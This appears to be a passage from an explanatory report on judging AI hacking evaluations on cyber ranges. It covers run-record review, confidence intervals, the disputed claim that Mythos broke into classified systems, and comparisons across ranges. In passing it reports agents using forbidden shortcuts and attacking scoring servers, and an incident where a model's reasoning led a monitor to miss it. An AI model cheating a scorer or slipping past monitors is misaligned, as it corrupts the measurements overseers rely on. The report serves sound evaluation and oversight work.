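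All three intervals assume that the runs were independent. If later agents used material that an earlier one left behind, as happened in July, ten runs contain less information than ten separate attempts, and the intervals are too narrow.

### Releasing part of a record

A tester who can't publish full run records can still publish parts of them, or let someone else read them.

A written summary is the easiest thing to clear for release. AISI's incident report, for example, gives the number of runs, the models involved, what triggered the search and AISI's own mistakes. Readers can check whether the account is consistent, but they have to trust the author's choice of what to include.

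A tester can publish **counts by type of fault** while revealing almost nothing about the network. The tester could write, "We read all 10 records. One success used a forbidden shortcut, one failure followed a broken tool, and nobody helped the agent." Readers can then recalculate the score under whichever rule they prefer. The tester should count faults in successful and failed runs separately, because a failed attempt to cheat does not inflate a score. Readers still cannot tell whether the reviewers misclassified or missed any cases. CAISI recommends that evaluators who cannot share records publish the test configuration and their review method. Publishing how many known examples of cheating the method missed would also help. AISI estimated this figure for its monitor but left it out of its account of the July study.

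**Redacted excerpts** let readers judge a case for themselves, but the tester can choose flattering ones. The tester can reduce this problem by setting a rule in advance, such as releasing the last 20 commands of every successful run, or by letting an outsider pick the runs at random. CAISI suggests sharing data on a representative subset of tasks, so that the rest stay unseen for future tests.

Redaction can also remove evidence that a checker needs. A forbidden shortcut often involves using the wrong machine, so if the machine names are blacked out, a reader cannot tell a legitimate attack from cheating. Consistent labels such as "target server", "scoring server" and "outside the range" would preserve the distinction without revealing the real names. Even with such labels, excerpts are a poor way to find links between runs.

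A complete record gives a much fuller view of a single run. Anthropic released the record of Claude Mythos 5's incident so that others could build on its analysis. Readers can test Anthropic's interpretation against each step, but they cannot tell how often such behaviour occurs from one run that the company selected because it was alarming. For a closed range, a tester could release the complete record of a run on a retired scenario.

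#### Open-source tools and a second reader

A second reader can search the run records with Inspect Scout, an open-source program that AISI built with the software company Meridian Labs. Meridian Labs says it can detect misconfigured environments and refusals, among other things. The program can search for fixed patterns or use an AI model to assess the text, and users can compare its results with labels assigned by people.

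Transect (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a newer tool that builds on Inspect Scout, is meant for very long runs. It places an agent's activities, token use and helper agents on one timeline. Some of its scanners only extract recorded events, such as a message from a human operator. Others use AI models, called judges, to label what the agent was doing. Each label links to the part of the record it came from, so a reader can check it.

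The user writes one configuration for a whole family of tests, such as a cyber range, and defines in it the behaviour to look for. A tester could publish this configuration while keeping the records closed, and outsiders could then criticise the definitions. If the tester also published the stored labels, readers could recount them but couldn't trace a label back to the command behind it. The second reader needs the records for that, perhaps as a cleared reviewer working in the tester's offices.

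Even with full access, the tool does not check everything. Pilditch and colleagues note that readers can re-examine stored results without rerunning the judges, but that rerunning them may produce different labels. Even when several judges agree on a label, they may all be making the same mistake. Checking whether the label is correct requires comparing it with a trusted answer, usually an expert's validated judgement.

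Faults are especially easy to miss in the work of helper agents. Helpers produced 89% of the about 13 million tokens in the AI research run that Pilditch and colleagues used as a demonstration. Transect labels a helper by the instructions it received, which may differ from what it did. A helper told to read the documentation could attack the scoring server and still get a harmless label.

The second reader may also share the tester's blind spots. Three of Transect's four authors work at AISI, so someone who uses its standard settings to check an AISI result is relying partly on AISI's own ideas about what can go wrong. The code is open, so the reader can add other searches, at least one of which should ignore the agent's reasoning. Anthropic tried monitors that read the models' reasoning on its earlier incidents. They would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led the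 monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A plain search of the commands for public internet addresses would not be affected by that reasoning.

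## Weighing a headline claim from outside

Most people who hear about a closed test will never see its run records or speak to anyone who has. They have only a one-sentence claim, perhaps in a news story. They can still judge how much that claim supports, but they need to work out what it means before asking whether it is true.

The verb in a headline claim deserves the closest attention, because "found flaws in", "broke into" and "took over" describe very different results, and people retelling a story often swap one for another. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker might be able to use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. An agent can find a vulnerability without managing to exploit it, or exploit it and gain only one unimportant machine. If the wording is vague, it is safer to assume the smallest achievement that fits it.

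A reader also needs to know what the agent attacked, what access it started with, what defended the target and how much people helped. An agent doesn't need much skill to break into a network if it starts with an administrator's password, nobody is watching the network and an engineer corrects its mistakes. If a report leaves out one of these details, that is weak evidence that the test was easy in that respect, since a tester whose model had beaten an alert security team would probably have mentioned the team.

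The number of runs and the source also need checking. AISI's report of a test is one step removed from the run records its staff read, and a newspaper's summary of that report is two steps removed. Qualifications tend to get lost at each step. It also helps to count sources instead of articles, because ten stories that quote the same official have only one source between them.

### The arithmetic of small counts

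If the claim gives the number of successes and attempts, the reader can calculate an exact 95% interval for the underlying success rate. The lower end is the rate at which a result this good or better would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which a result this bad or worse would be equally rare. For example, a model with success rate *p* succeeds 12 times in a row with probability *p*¹², so the lower end for a score of 12 out of 12 is found by setting *p*¹² to 0.025, which gives *p* = 0.735. Free online calculators can compute the interval for other scores.

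| Reported result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |

A perfect score in 12 runs is therefore compatible with a model that fails about a quarter of the time. Raising the lower bound to 90% would take 36 straight successes. Some testers may quote a lower bound of 78% for 12 of 12, which is also correct. That figure comes from a one-sided interval, which puts the whole 5% chance of error at the lower end.

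A large gap between two small counts can be due to chance. On the same range, AISI recorded 3 successes in 10 runs for one version of Claude Mythos Preview and 6 in 10 for a later version. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, calculates how often luck alone would produce such a gap. The two versions had nine successes in 20 runs between them. If the version made no difference, those nine successes could fall on any of the 20 runs, which gives 167,960 equally likely arrangements. The older version gets three or fewer successes in 31,060 of them, or 18.5%. The newer version gets three or fewer equally often, so luck would produce a gap at least this wide about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37).

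That is weak evidence that the newer version is better at this range, but it doesn't show that the two are equal. If each version had kept its success rate over 30 runs, with 9 successes against 18, the p-value would have been about 0.04. The newer version also finished AISI's industrial range, which the older one never did.

#### Hidden failures and best results

All these figures hold only if the tester reported every run. Suppose a tester announces 12 of 12 but began 24 runs and dropped 12 failures as technical faults. The true result is 12 of 24, with an interval of 29% to 71%, which lies entirely below the interval for 12 of 12.

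When a report doesn't give the number of discarded runs, a reader can work out how many hidden failures would overturn its conclusion. If the report concludes that an AI succeeded in more than half its runs, it would take 12 hidden failures to overturn that conclusion when the reported result is 12 of 12, but only two when it is 6 of 10. Losing two runs in a dozen is quite believable on a complicated network, so the conclusion from 6 of 10 depends heavily on the tester's candour.

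Reporting only the best of several batches has a similar effect. A model with a true success rate of 30% has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least six times in ten runs. If the tester tries five prompts, with ten runs each, and the choice of prompt makes no real difference, the chance that at least one batch reaches six successes rises to 22%. With ten prompts, it is 38%. The same calculation applies to ten equally good models, so the top score in a large comparison is often partly due to luck and will tend to fall if the model is tested again.

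Counting a scenario as solved after a single success further widens the range of success rates that could lie behind a headline figure. If each of the 15 scenarios behind OpenAI's 73% for GPT-5.4 Thinking had the full 16 trials, anywhere from 11 successes in 240 trials (under 5%) to 176 (73%) could give the same headline figure. Readers can calculate this range because OpenAI disclosed its rule. Without the rule, they might easily mistake 73% for the chance of success on a single attempt.

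### The claim about Mythos and classified systems

A claim that spread widely in June 2026 came with no count. On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and did so in hours, not weeks. He attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), General Joshua Rudd, who also leads the military's Cyber Command. The NSA is the US electronic spying agency and also helps protect classified networks.

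Rudd was not at the hearing to confirm or correct the remark. *AI and the American Dream* (2026), the Senate Banking Committee's official hearing page, lists four witnesses, one from a trade association and three from research organisations. The committee webcasts its hearings, so anyone who needs Warner's exact words can look for the recording.

The wording changed as the story spread. The Economist quoted Warner accurately, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, but social media users then turned the quotation into "NSA confirms a breach". Warner had said "our classified systems", which could mean the whole government's, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* narrowed this to the NSA's.

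Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, then warned against reading the quotation literally. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", and said he should have added caveats. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports a later post in which Joshi said a US official had told him that Warner misunderstood Rudd. The official said the work took place on internal networks and was red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack an organisation's own systems to find weaknesses.

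The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) gave the fullest account on 23 June. An unnamed US official said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems, and that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

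Those two accounts leave most of a reader's questions open.

| Question | What the public accounts give | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What did the testers measure? | "Broke into" (Warner), or found vulnerabilities (the official) | Whether anyone exploited the flaws, and what that gained |
| What was the target? | Sensitive government systems | How many systems, and who ran them |
| What was the starting access? | Internal networks, according to Joshi's source | Passwords, accounts and network plans |
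| What was the defence? | Nothing | Whether anyone was watching or could respond |
| How much did people help? | Authorised testers used the model | How the people and the model divided the work |
| How many runs were there? | Nothing | Attempts, failures and discarded runs |
| Who says so? | A senator citing a general, and at least one unnamed official | A named person who has read the records |

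"Almost all" can't be turned into a confidence interval without the number of systems tested. If it meant 9 of 10 systems, the exact interval would be 55% to nearly 100%, but it would apply to all the government's classified systems only if the testers had picked those ten at random. A team hunting for weaknesses would more likely pick systems it had reason to worry about. The comparison with "weeks" has no stated basis either. The NSA may have timed a human team on the same systems, or the word may have been a general's rough impression.

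Even the version of the model tested is unclear. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, and that most other organisations with access were using it to scan their own systems for exploitable flaws. Mythos 5 arrived in June, around the time of the hearing. Mythos Preview is more likely, because the test must have finished before Warner spoke, but some partners may have received Mythos 5 early.

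The amount of human help could matter a great deal. According to *Financial Times* (2026), Small Wars Journal's summary of that newspaper's reporting, about six Anthropic engineers are at the NSA to help it use Mythos. No public account connects them with this test. If they took part, the result would show what an expert team can do with a powerful tool, which is a real threat but a different one from a model acting alone.

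Nobody has released the scenario, scoring rule or network description that outsiders would need to compare this test of government systems with AISI's range results. Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* argues that the NSA must have used replicas of its classified networks. That is a reasonable guess, since an agency would hesitate to let an AI agent attack live systems, but the post gives no source for it. The Associated Press account refers only to government systems. If the testers used the real networks, success would be stronger evidence about those networks than success on a replica. If they used a replica, a fault in it, like the router error on AISI's newest range, might have made the attack easier.

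### A worked example in probabilities

Bayes' rule can combine the two statements. All the numbers here are invented to show the method.

The first step is to define the claim precisely. The strong reading is that Mythos gained working access to nearly all the classified systems in the test within hours. The alternative is anything weaker, such as finding serious flaws that nobody exploited, or breaking into a few systems with a lot of human help.

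A reader might initially give the strong reading a 20% chance. Mythos Preview had finished AISI's undefended range in only some of its runs, so near-total success against government systems is unlikely but not absurd.

The reader then asks how likely Warner was to make his statement under each reading. Suppose the chance is 0.9 if the strong reading is true. If it is false, Warner might still have said the same thing because he misunderstood Rudd or shortened a longer explanation, so suppose the chance is 0.3. The new probability is

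(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 ÷ 0.42 = 43%.

Next comes the statement to the Associated Press. An official who knew that Mythos had entered nearly every system would be unlikely to stress the difference between finding a flaw and exploiting it, so suppose the chance is 0.1. If the strong reading is false, that is a natural correction to make, so suppose the chance is 0.6. The probability falls to

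(0.43 × 0.1) ÷ (0.43 × 0.1 + 0.57 × 0.6) = 11%.

The calculation is easier in odds. A chance of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Warner's statement is three times as likely under the strong reading (0.9 ÷ 0.3), which makes the odds 3 to 4. The official's statement is six times as likely under the alternative (0.6 ÷ 0.1), which makes them 3 to 24, or 1 to 8 (about 11%). The statements affect the result only through these ratios, so a reader needs to judge how much more likely each statement is under one reading than the other, not the exact chances. The result also depends on the starting point, and a reader who began at 50% would end at 33%.

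#### Counting the same source twice

Joshi's source and the Associated Press' source may be the same person, or two people repeating the same internal briefing. A reader who treated them as independent, and gave both statements the same ratio, would cut the odds from 1:8 to 1:48, or about 2%. That would be far too confident, because if the second statement only repeats the first, the estimate should stay at 11%.

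Reprints are easier to spot. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* carries the Associated Press report. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) retells it and notes that it rests on a single unnamed official. Neither gives a reader who has already taken the AP report into account reason to change the estimate again.

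The refusals to comment should also have almost no effect on how likely we think the claim is to be true. The NSA would probably decline to discuss a classified test regardless of whether Mythos had taken over every system or none. Anthropic was in a dispute with the government over its models and would have had good reason to stay quiet in either case.

### Speakers' interests

A claim deserves less weight if the speaker would probably have made it whether or not it was true. Warner used the test to argue for mandatory checks on advanced models before release, and an alarming result helps that argument. On 21 July, he announced a bill to require such testing (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda*, 2026). The prepared text of the speech does not repeat the claim about classified systems. He may have come to doubt it, been asked not to discuss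 it, or left it out because he had six bills to cover.

The senator's interest makes it more likely that he picked the most dramatic version of what he had heard. It does not mean that he invented anything, since misquoting the head of the NSA in public would risk his reputation and his access to future briefings. A senator is also much more likely to mention one startling test at a hearing than several dull ones, which is a selection effect like the one with batches of runs.

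The unnamed official's interests are mixed. Officials have an obvious reason to play down weaknesses in classified systems, and nobody can hold an anonymous one to account. But the administration had just restricted Anthropic's models, and an account of Mythos overrunning the government's networks would have helped to justify that. Passing up that account makes the official somewhat more believable. The official also chose words carefully, saying that finding flaws within hours "does not mean" that the model exploited them in that time, but not saying that it failed to or that nobody exploited them later.

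A reader can account for these doubts by changing the likelihoods in the example. A reader who thinks Warner would quite probably have made his statement even if the strong reading were false might raise 0.3 to 0.6. One who thinks an official would quite possibly have played down the result even if the strong reading were true might raise 0.1 to 0.4.

| Assumption about the speakers | After Warner's statement | After the official's statement |
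|---|---|---|
| As in the first example | 43% | 11% |
| Warner was likely to exaggerate | 27% | 6% |
| The official was likely to play it down | 43% | 33% |
| Both | 27% | 20% |

In the last row, the two statements cancel out and the reader is back at 20%. Reasonable people could defend any of these rows, so the result is a range of about 6% to 33%, and even that depends on starting at 20%. The exercise is still useful for finding where two readers disagree. If one ends at 6% and the other at 33%, they can discuss whether a US official would mislead a news agency about this test instead of arguing about AI in general.

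Some people treated the government's next step as confirmation. On 12 June, the day after the hearing, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Virtual Uncle argued that Warner's remark explained the order, and that the government's real worry was the model's ability to attack networks. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) gave a different account on 4 August, writing that the department had cited an undisclosed national security concern, "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding" (a jailbreak is a way of getting round a model's safeguards). If that description is right, the order would have come whatever happened in the test and should not change anyone's estimate. If it was a cover for the real reason, the order would support the strong reading, but nobody has published evidence of that.

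### What an honest reader may still conclude

A reader can be fairly confident that US agencies tested Mythos against sensitive government systems and that it quickly found real weaknesses. Both accounts support this, though they disagree about how far the model got. The claim also fits what other organisations were doing with Mythos at the time, and AISI's published results make it unsurprising.

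Every account with a source describes an authorised test, so it would be wrong to report that an AI hacked the NSA. The evidence also does not show that Mythos was better at this than its rivals. In a letter that the Associated Press quoted, more than 100 cybersecurity specialists called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". The signatories wanted the government to lift its restrictions, so they had an interest in making the model sound ordinary. However, no public result from this test contradicts them.

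In November, GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened network in all 12 of its runs. That result makes it much easier to believe that AI can now break into well-secured systems, but it is little evidence of what Mythos did before 11 June, because Astra is a different model and was tested at least five months later.

A writer who has to mention the claim could say: "An unnamed US official said that Mythos found vulnerabilities in sensitive government systems within hours during an authorised test. Senator Mark Warner said it broke into almost all of them, but nobody has published evidence for that." Moving the second sentence further down the article would be risky. Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, told Straight Arrow that corrections often fail to reach the people who saw the original claim.

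The remaining doubt matters more for some decisions than for others. The owner of a sensitive network has good reason to look for similar flaws even if the strong reading has only an 11% chance of being true, because the search is useful anyway and a successful attack could be disastrous. Warner's case for mandatory testing also holds without the strong reading, since finding serious flaws within hours is reason enough to test a model before release. But a government choosing between models or setting a capability threshold needs a success rate, which this claim can't provide.

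Three numbers would help more than more anonymous briefings: how many systems the agencies tested, how many of those Mythos entered without human help, and how long each entry took. The NSA could release them without naming a system or describing a flaw, although it might argue that even the totals would encourage attackers. Members of the intelligence committees may be able to ask for them in private. A new test might have been difficult at the time. Joshi's source said the NSA's red teams had lost access to Mythos, although another person told Defense One that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions.

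## Repeating the test on a different range

Outsiders who can't get into a closed range can still use another range to test the broad claim that a model can break into networks of a certain kind. Their results can't confirm that the model finished the closed range in 3 of 10 attempts.

### What agreement between ranges proves

Agreement between two ranges is stronger evidence when the ranges are likely to fail for different reasons. Suppose each range has a 10% chance of giving a misleading result. If their faults are unrelated, both will mislead about 1% of the time. If both were built from the same template, and most of the risk comes from that template, both may mislead about 8% of the time, so a matching result from the second range adds very little evidence.

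A shared fault can push scores in either direction. If several ranges copied the router error in AISI's Zero Energy, they would all make models look better at breaking in from outside. A shared fault that makes the goal unreachable would make models look worse, and it can be hard to notice. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that builds ranges automatically by chaining known vulnerabilities. Of 200 candidate networks in one experiment, 190 passed checks that the machines and services were running, but the testing agent completed the attack on only 120. A builder who trusted the checks would have kept 70 networks with no proven route to the goal. Every model might fail on those networks, and the failures would look like consistent evidence that AI is bad at hacking.

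Disagreement between two ranges is just as hard to interpret, because both may be sound but measure different skills. In July 2026, AISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks but only the older Claude Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, its 32-step range. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell below the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan.

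Small changes to the scenario also affect the results a lot. Jiang and colleagues tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on the same networks with three amounts of information. It completed 15.4% of the attacks when given only the entry address and the goal, and 20.1% when also given a map. When the researchers added the services, their known vulnerabilities and any passwords it needed, it completed 55.7%. The size of the network mattered less. Increasing the number of visible machines from about 7 to about 50 lowered Kimi K3's completion rate by roughly ten percentage points and made it take about 70% longer.

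A team planning a replication should copy the closed test's starting information, budget and goal as closely as it can, and say beforehand what result would count against the claim. Otherwise it can explain away any mismatch as a difference between the ranges.

### Measurements from other closed ranges

#### Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra

The security lab Irregular compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on three private sets of tests. FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. CyScenarioBench contains ten long attack scenarios, and the Atomic Challenges test single skills.

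| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
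| Atomic, avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

The result points the same way as Zero Energy, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every finished run and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This agreement is useful support because the tests differ so much. But Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", while AISI watched it take over a hardened network 11 times. These findings can both be right, because a company network has many services, accounts and connections, and an intruder needs only one workable route through them. Some of Irregular's targets are single products, where there may be no way round a strong defence.

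The table also casts some doubt on Irregular's difficulty levels, which are predictions. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The labels may be wrong, or the Hard set may happen to suit AI models. A reader with the challenges could find out which, but Irregular keeps its environments private to avoid contamination. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* explains that it shares "only aggregate findings" from its long scenarios, along with a published account of the method.

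Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. AISI also lists a joint study with Irregular on how token budgets affect cyber scores. That study probably improved both organisations' methods, but it means they may share assumptions about how to run an agent.

#### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen tested 18 models in its first index, published in September 2026. Each model controlled an attacking machine and typed commands one at a time, without a harness to organise its work. The index averages two scores:

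- The attack score measures how far the model gets through seven stages of an intrusion, from scanning the network to controlling its main administrator account. Booz Allen ran the test both with a stolen login and without one.
- The vulnerability score measures whether the model can find flaws in compiled programs without seeing the source code. One flaw was planted in a small program and one was a real flaw in a large library.

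Booz Allen checked the models' progress against network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors, which is much better than trusting a model's own account. Claude Mythos had the highest overall score at 80, compared with 49 for Grok 4.5 and 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models with the same average can have different strengths. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 both scored 38 overall, but Muse Spark scored 56 for attacking and 20 for finding flaws, while Kimi K3 scored 38 for both.

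Outsiders would need more detail to interpret the numbers. Booz Allen repeated each test but gave neither the number of repeats nor a margin of error, and its description of the method omits the point values for the seven stages. It also wrote that nine leading models all scored zero on the real flaw, and then that Claude Mythos understood the flaw well enough to exploit it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* points out that both statements appear in the same paragraph, with nothing to reconcile them.

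Booz Allen (2026) also has a commercial reason to describe the overall threat in alarming terms, because it announced the index in the same press release as Guile, its product for defending against autonomous attackers. It has less obvious reason to favour one AI company over another, so the ranking deserves more trust than the firm's claim that its countermeasures cut attackers' success by more than 95%.

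Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) covered 30 models by 28 October, 12 of them new, so a reader comparing rankings needs to check the date. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 now leads and gained full control of the network in every attempt, with and without a login.

#### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, the British and American government institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished one run in ten. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

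With so few runs, the average number of steps says more about Kimi K3 than the single complete takeover does.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model tries to turn 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

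This assessment should count as one set of tests, even though two governments signed it. A fault in The Last Ones would have misled both institutes. The ExploitBench result is the better check on the range result, because a university built that test for another purpose and the models ranked in the same order on it.

### Ranges that outsiders can obtain

In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) included ten small ranges in a larger collection of tests and published the scripts and configurations. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 60% of the ranges, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and alias1, a model from the researchers' own company, each solved 50%. GPT-5 therefore led by only one range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than GPT-5 on the hacking puzzles in the same collection, scoring 46% on Cybench to GPT-5's 28%.

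Several of these exercises are vulnerable practice machines from VulnHub, a public library whose users post solutions online. They test much less movement between machines than The Last Ones does, so "range" is a loose term for them. There is also a serious possibility of contamination, meaning that the models saw the solutions in training. But anyone can inspect the exercises and identify these weaknesses, which outsiders can't do with a closed range.

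The open range from Liu and colleagues is much closer to a company network. It includes decoy machines, antivirus software and, in some networks, an AI defender that reacts to suspicious activity. Its results also show that a ranking can change with the number of attempts. On a single attempt, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max came second with 19.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 was well behind with 12.2%. Averaged over three attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 was second with 15.0% and Qwen had 13.0%. Only GPT-5.5 had a large enough lead to keep its place above the others on both measures. The percentages fit a total of 41 tasks, so the single-attempt gap between Qwen and Claude was three tasks.

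RangeBench, by Jiang and colleagues, is the largest collection, with 1,148 networks. The software built 287 attack routes and placed each in four networks of different sizes, so the collection contains fewer separate tests than networks. With full information, Kimi K3 completed 55.7% of the attacks, GLM-5.2 41.2%, DeepSeek V4-Pro 36.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 23.5%.

The distinction matters for the five-point gap between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A rough test that treats all 1,148 networks as independent gives p ≈ 0.01, which looks convincing. If the networks provide only as much information as 287 independent ones, p is about 0.22, and the gap could easily be luck. The right p-value probably lies between the two.

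All the networks also have three layers and a single intended route, and each was added to the collection only after one agent had completed the attack. This guarantees that a solution exists, but it may leave out networks that only a stronger agent could solve. When Kimi K3 retried 150 rejected networks, it completed 12. An independent audit of 150 accepted networks found that the vulnerabilities in 146 of them still behaved like the originals.

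Researchers repeating a test can also reuse an existing harness. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) provides a deliberately simple one that works with different models, along with logs of past attacks and a program to replay them. Researchers who run the same harness on two ranges can rule it out as the cause of a difference in results. People without a range, or money for tokens, can use the logs to practise looking for faults that only run records show.

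| Test | Can outsiders get the range? | Can they get the models? | Could they rerun it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's three sets | No | GPT-6 Astra, but perhaps not the same version or safeguards | No |
| Booz Allen's index | No | Most, though some refuse without special access | No |
| Kimi K3 on The Last Ones | No | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 on ExploitBench | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CAIBench's ranges | Yes | Yes, while the companies still offer them | Yes |
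| Liu and colleagues' range | Yes | Yes, but Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes refuses | Mostly |
| RangeBench | Its source vulnerabilities are public, but the attack guides and full logs are for research only | Yes | Probably, for researchers who accept the terms |

### How far the rankings match

Three Chinese models appear in enough of these sources for a comparison.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
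|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 17 | 11 | Below GLM-5.2 |
| RangeBench, attacks completed with full information | 55.7% | 41.2% | 36.2% |
| Booz Allen, attack score | 38 | 47 | 34 |
| Booz Allen, vulnerability score | 38 | 27 | 13 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro comes last every time. The Last Ones and RangeBench rank the three models in the same order, which is encouraging because a British government body and a group of Chinese researchers produced them with very different methods. However, two random rankings of three models would match one time in six.

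Booz Allen's attack score reverses the order of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The lack of a harness may have hurt Kimi K3 more, or GLM-5.2 may have been lucky in a small number of runs. Booz Allen reports that GLM-5.2 reached the final objective and Kimi K3 stopped one stage earlier, so a single good run might explain much of the gap. Nobody outside the firm can tell which explanation is right without the run counts.

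The ranking of models matches across the two ranges better than their success rates do. On RangeBench, Kimi K3 broke into the first machine in 73.8% of its attempts with full information, and about three-quarters of those attempts went on to complete the attack. The Last Ones also gives the agent a foothold, but Kimi K3 finished it only once in ten tries. These results don't contradict each other, because the RangeBench attacks have three stages and the agent knew the vulnerabilities. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that a success rate on one range holds on the other.

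Comparisons of American models are harder because similar names can refer to different products. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Kimi K3 in Booz Allen's test, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost to it on RangeBench. If both names were shortened to "GPT-5.6", the results would seem to conflict when they may not. Luna also stopped much earlier than the other models, after a median of 86 tool calls compared with 138 for Kimi K3. Jiang and colleagues counted refusals and early stops as failures, whereas Liu and colleagues left out 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused. Leaving out refusals gives a better estimate of what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, while counting refusals and early stops as failures is closer to what an ordinary user would get.

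The reported gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also varies by source. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes the argument that GPT-5.5 equals Claude Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and the two models' early results on The Last Ones were almost the same. Booz Allen gave Claude Mythos 80 and GPT-5.5-Cyber 34. But its findings name the later Mythos 5, and GPT-5.5-Cyber is a specially tuned version of GPT-5.5, so the two comparisons cover different versions of the models as well as different tests.

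Most of the large differences between models appear in all these sources. GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the strongest American models were ahead of Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. The order of models with similar scores changes with the range, the harness and the number of attempts, so a buyer or an official shouldn't rely on that order.

### Publishing a substitute for a sensitive network

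The owner of a network replica often can't release it, but may be able to publish a substitute range. The substitute would have the same kinds of machines, defences and obstacles, but different names, products and flaws. Outsiders could then run their own tests on a range similar to the secret original.

The US military's research agency, DARPA, tried a version of this in the late 1990s to compare intrusion detection systems, programs that look for attacks in network traffic. The tests needed realistic traffic, but the Air Force could not release recordings from its bases because the recordings contained private messages and sensitive details. MIT Lincoln Laboratory therefore generated artificial traffic meant to resemble a base's, added attacks, and published the data with the attacks identified. The 1998 set had seven weeks of training data and two weeks of test data, and the 1999 set had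 three weeks of training data and two of test data.

Publication let outsiders examine the test as well as the systems being tested. John McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) argued that Lincoln Laboratory had not shown that its background traffic resembled real traffic. Harmless traffic determines how many false alarms a detector raises, so if the artificial traffic was cleaner than a real base's, a detector could score very well in the test and then overwhelm its users with false alarms. McHugh also complained that the laboratory had not published the measurements behind its claim of similarity.

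In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection* (2003), Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan described a more specific fault in the data. Every internet packet carries a number, the "time to live", that falls by one at each router. In the 1999 data, many attack packets had values of 126 or 253, while most normal packets had 127 or 254, probably because the laboratory had generated the attacks and the normal traffic on different machines. A detector could catch attacks by checking this number, without learning anything about the attacks themselves.

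Mahoney and Chan found such problems without the secret Air Force recordings. They compared the published data with real traffic from a university server and saw that the artificial traffic was too regular. They also suggested mixing real traffic into the artificial data as a partial remedy.

A substitute range could have the same weakness. Its builder might create all the machines on the attack route on one day and copy the decoys from an old template. An agent might then learn to follow the creation dates, and its score would be a poor measure of its ability to explore a real network. On a public range, someone would have a fair chance of spotting this.

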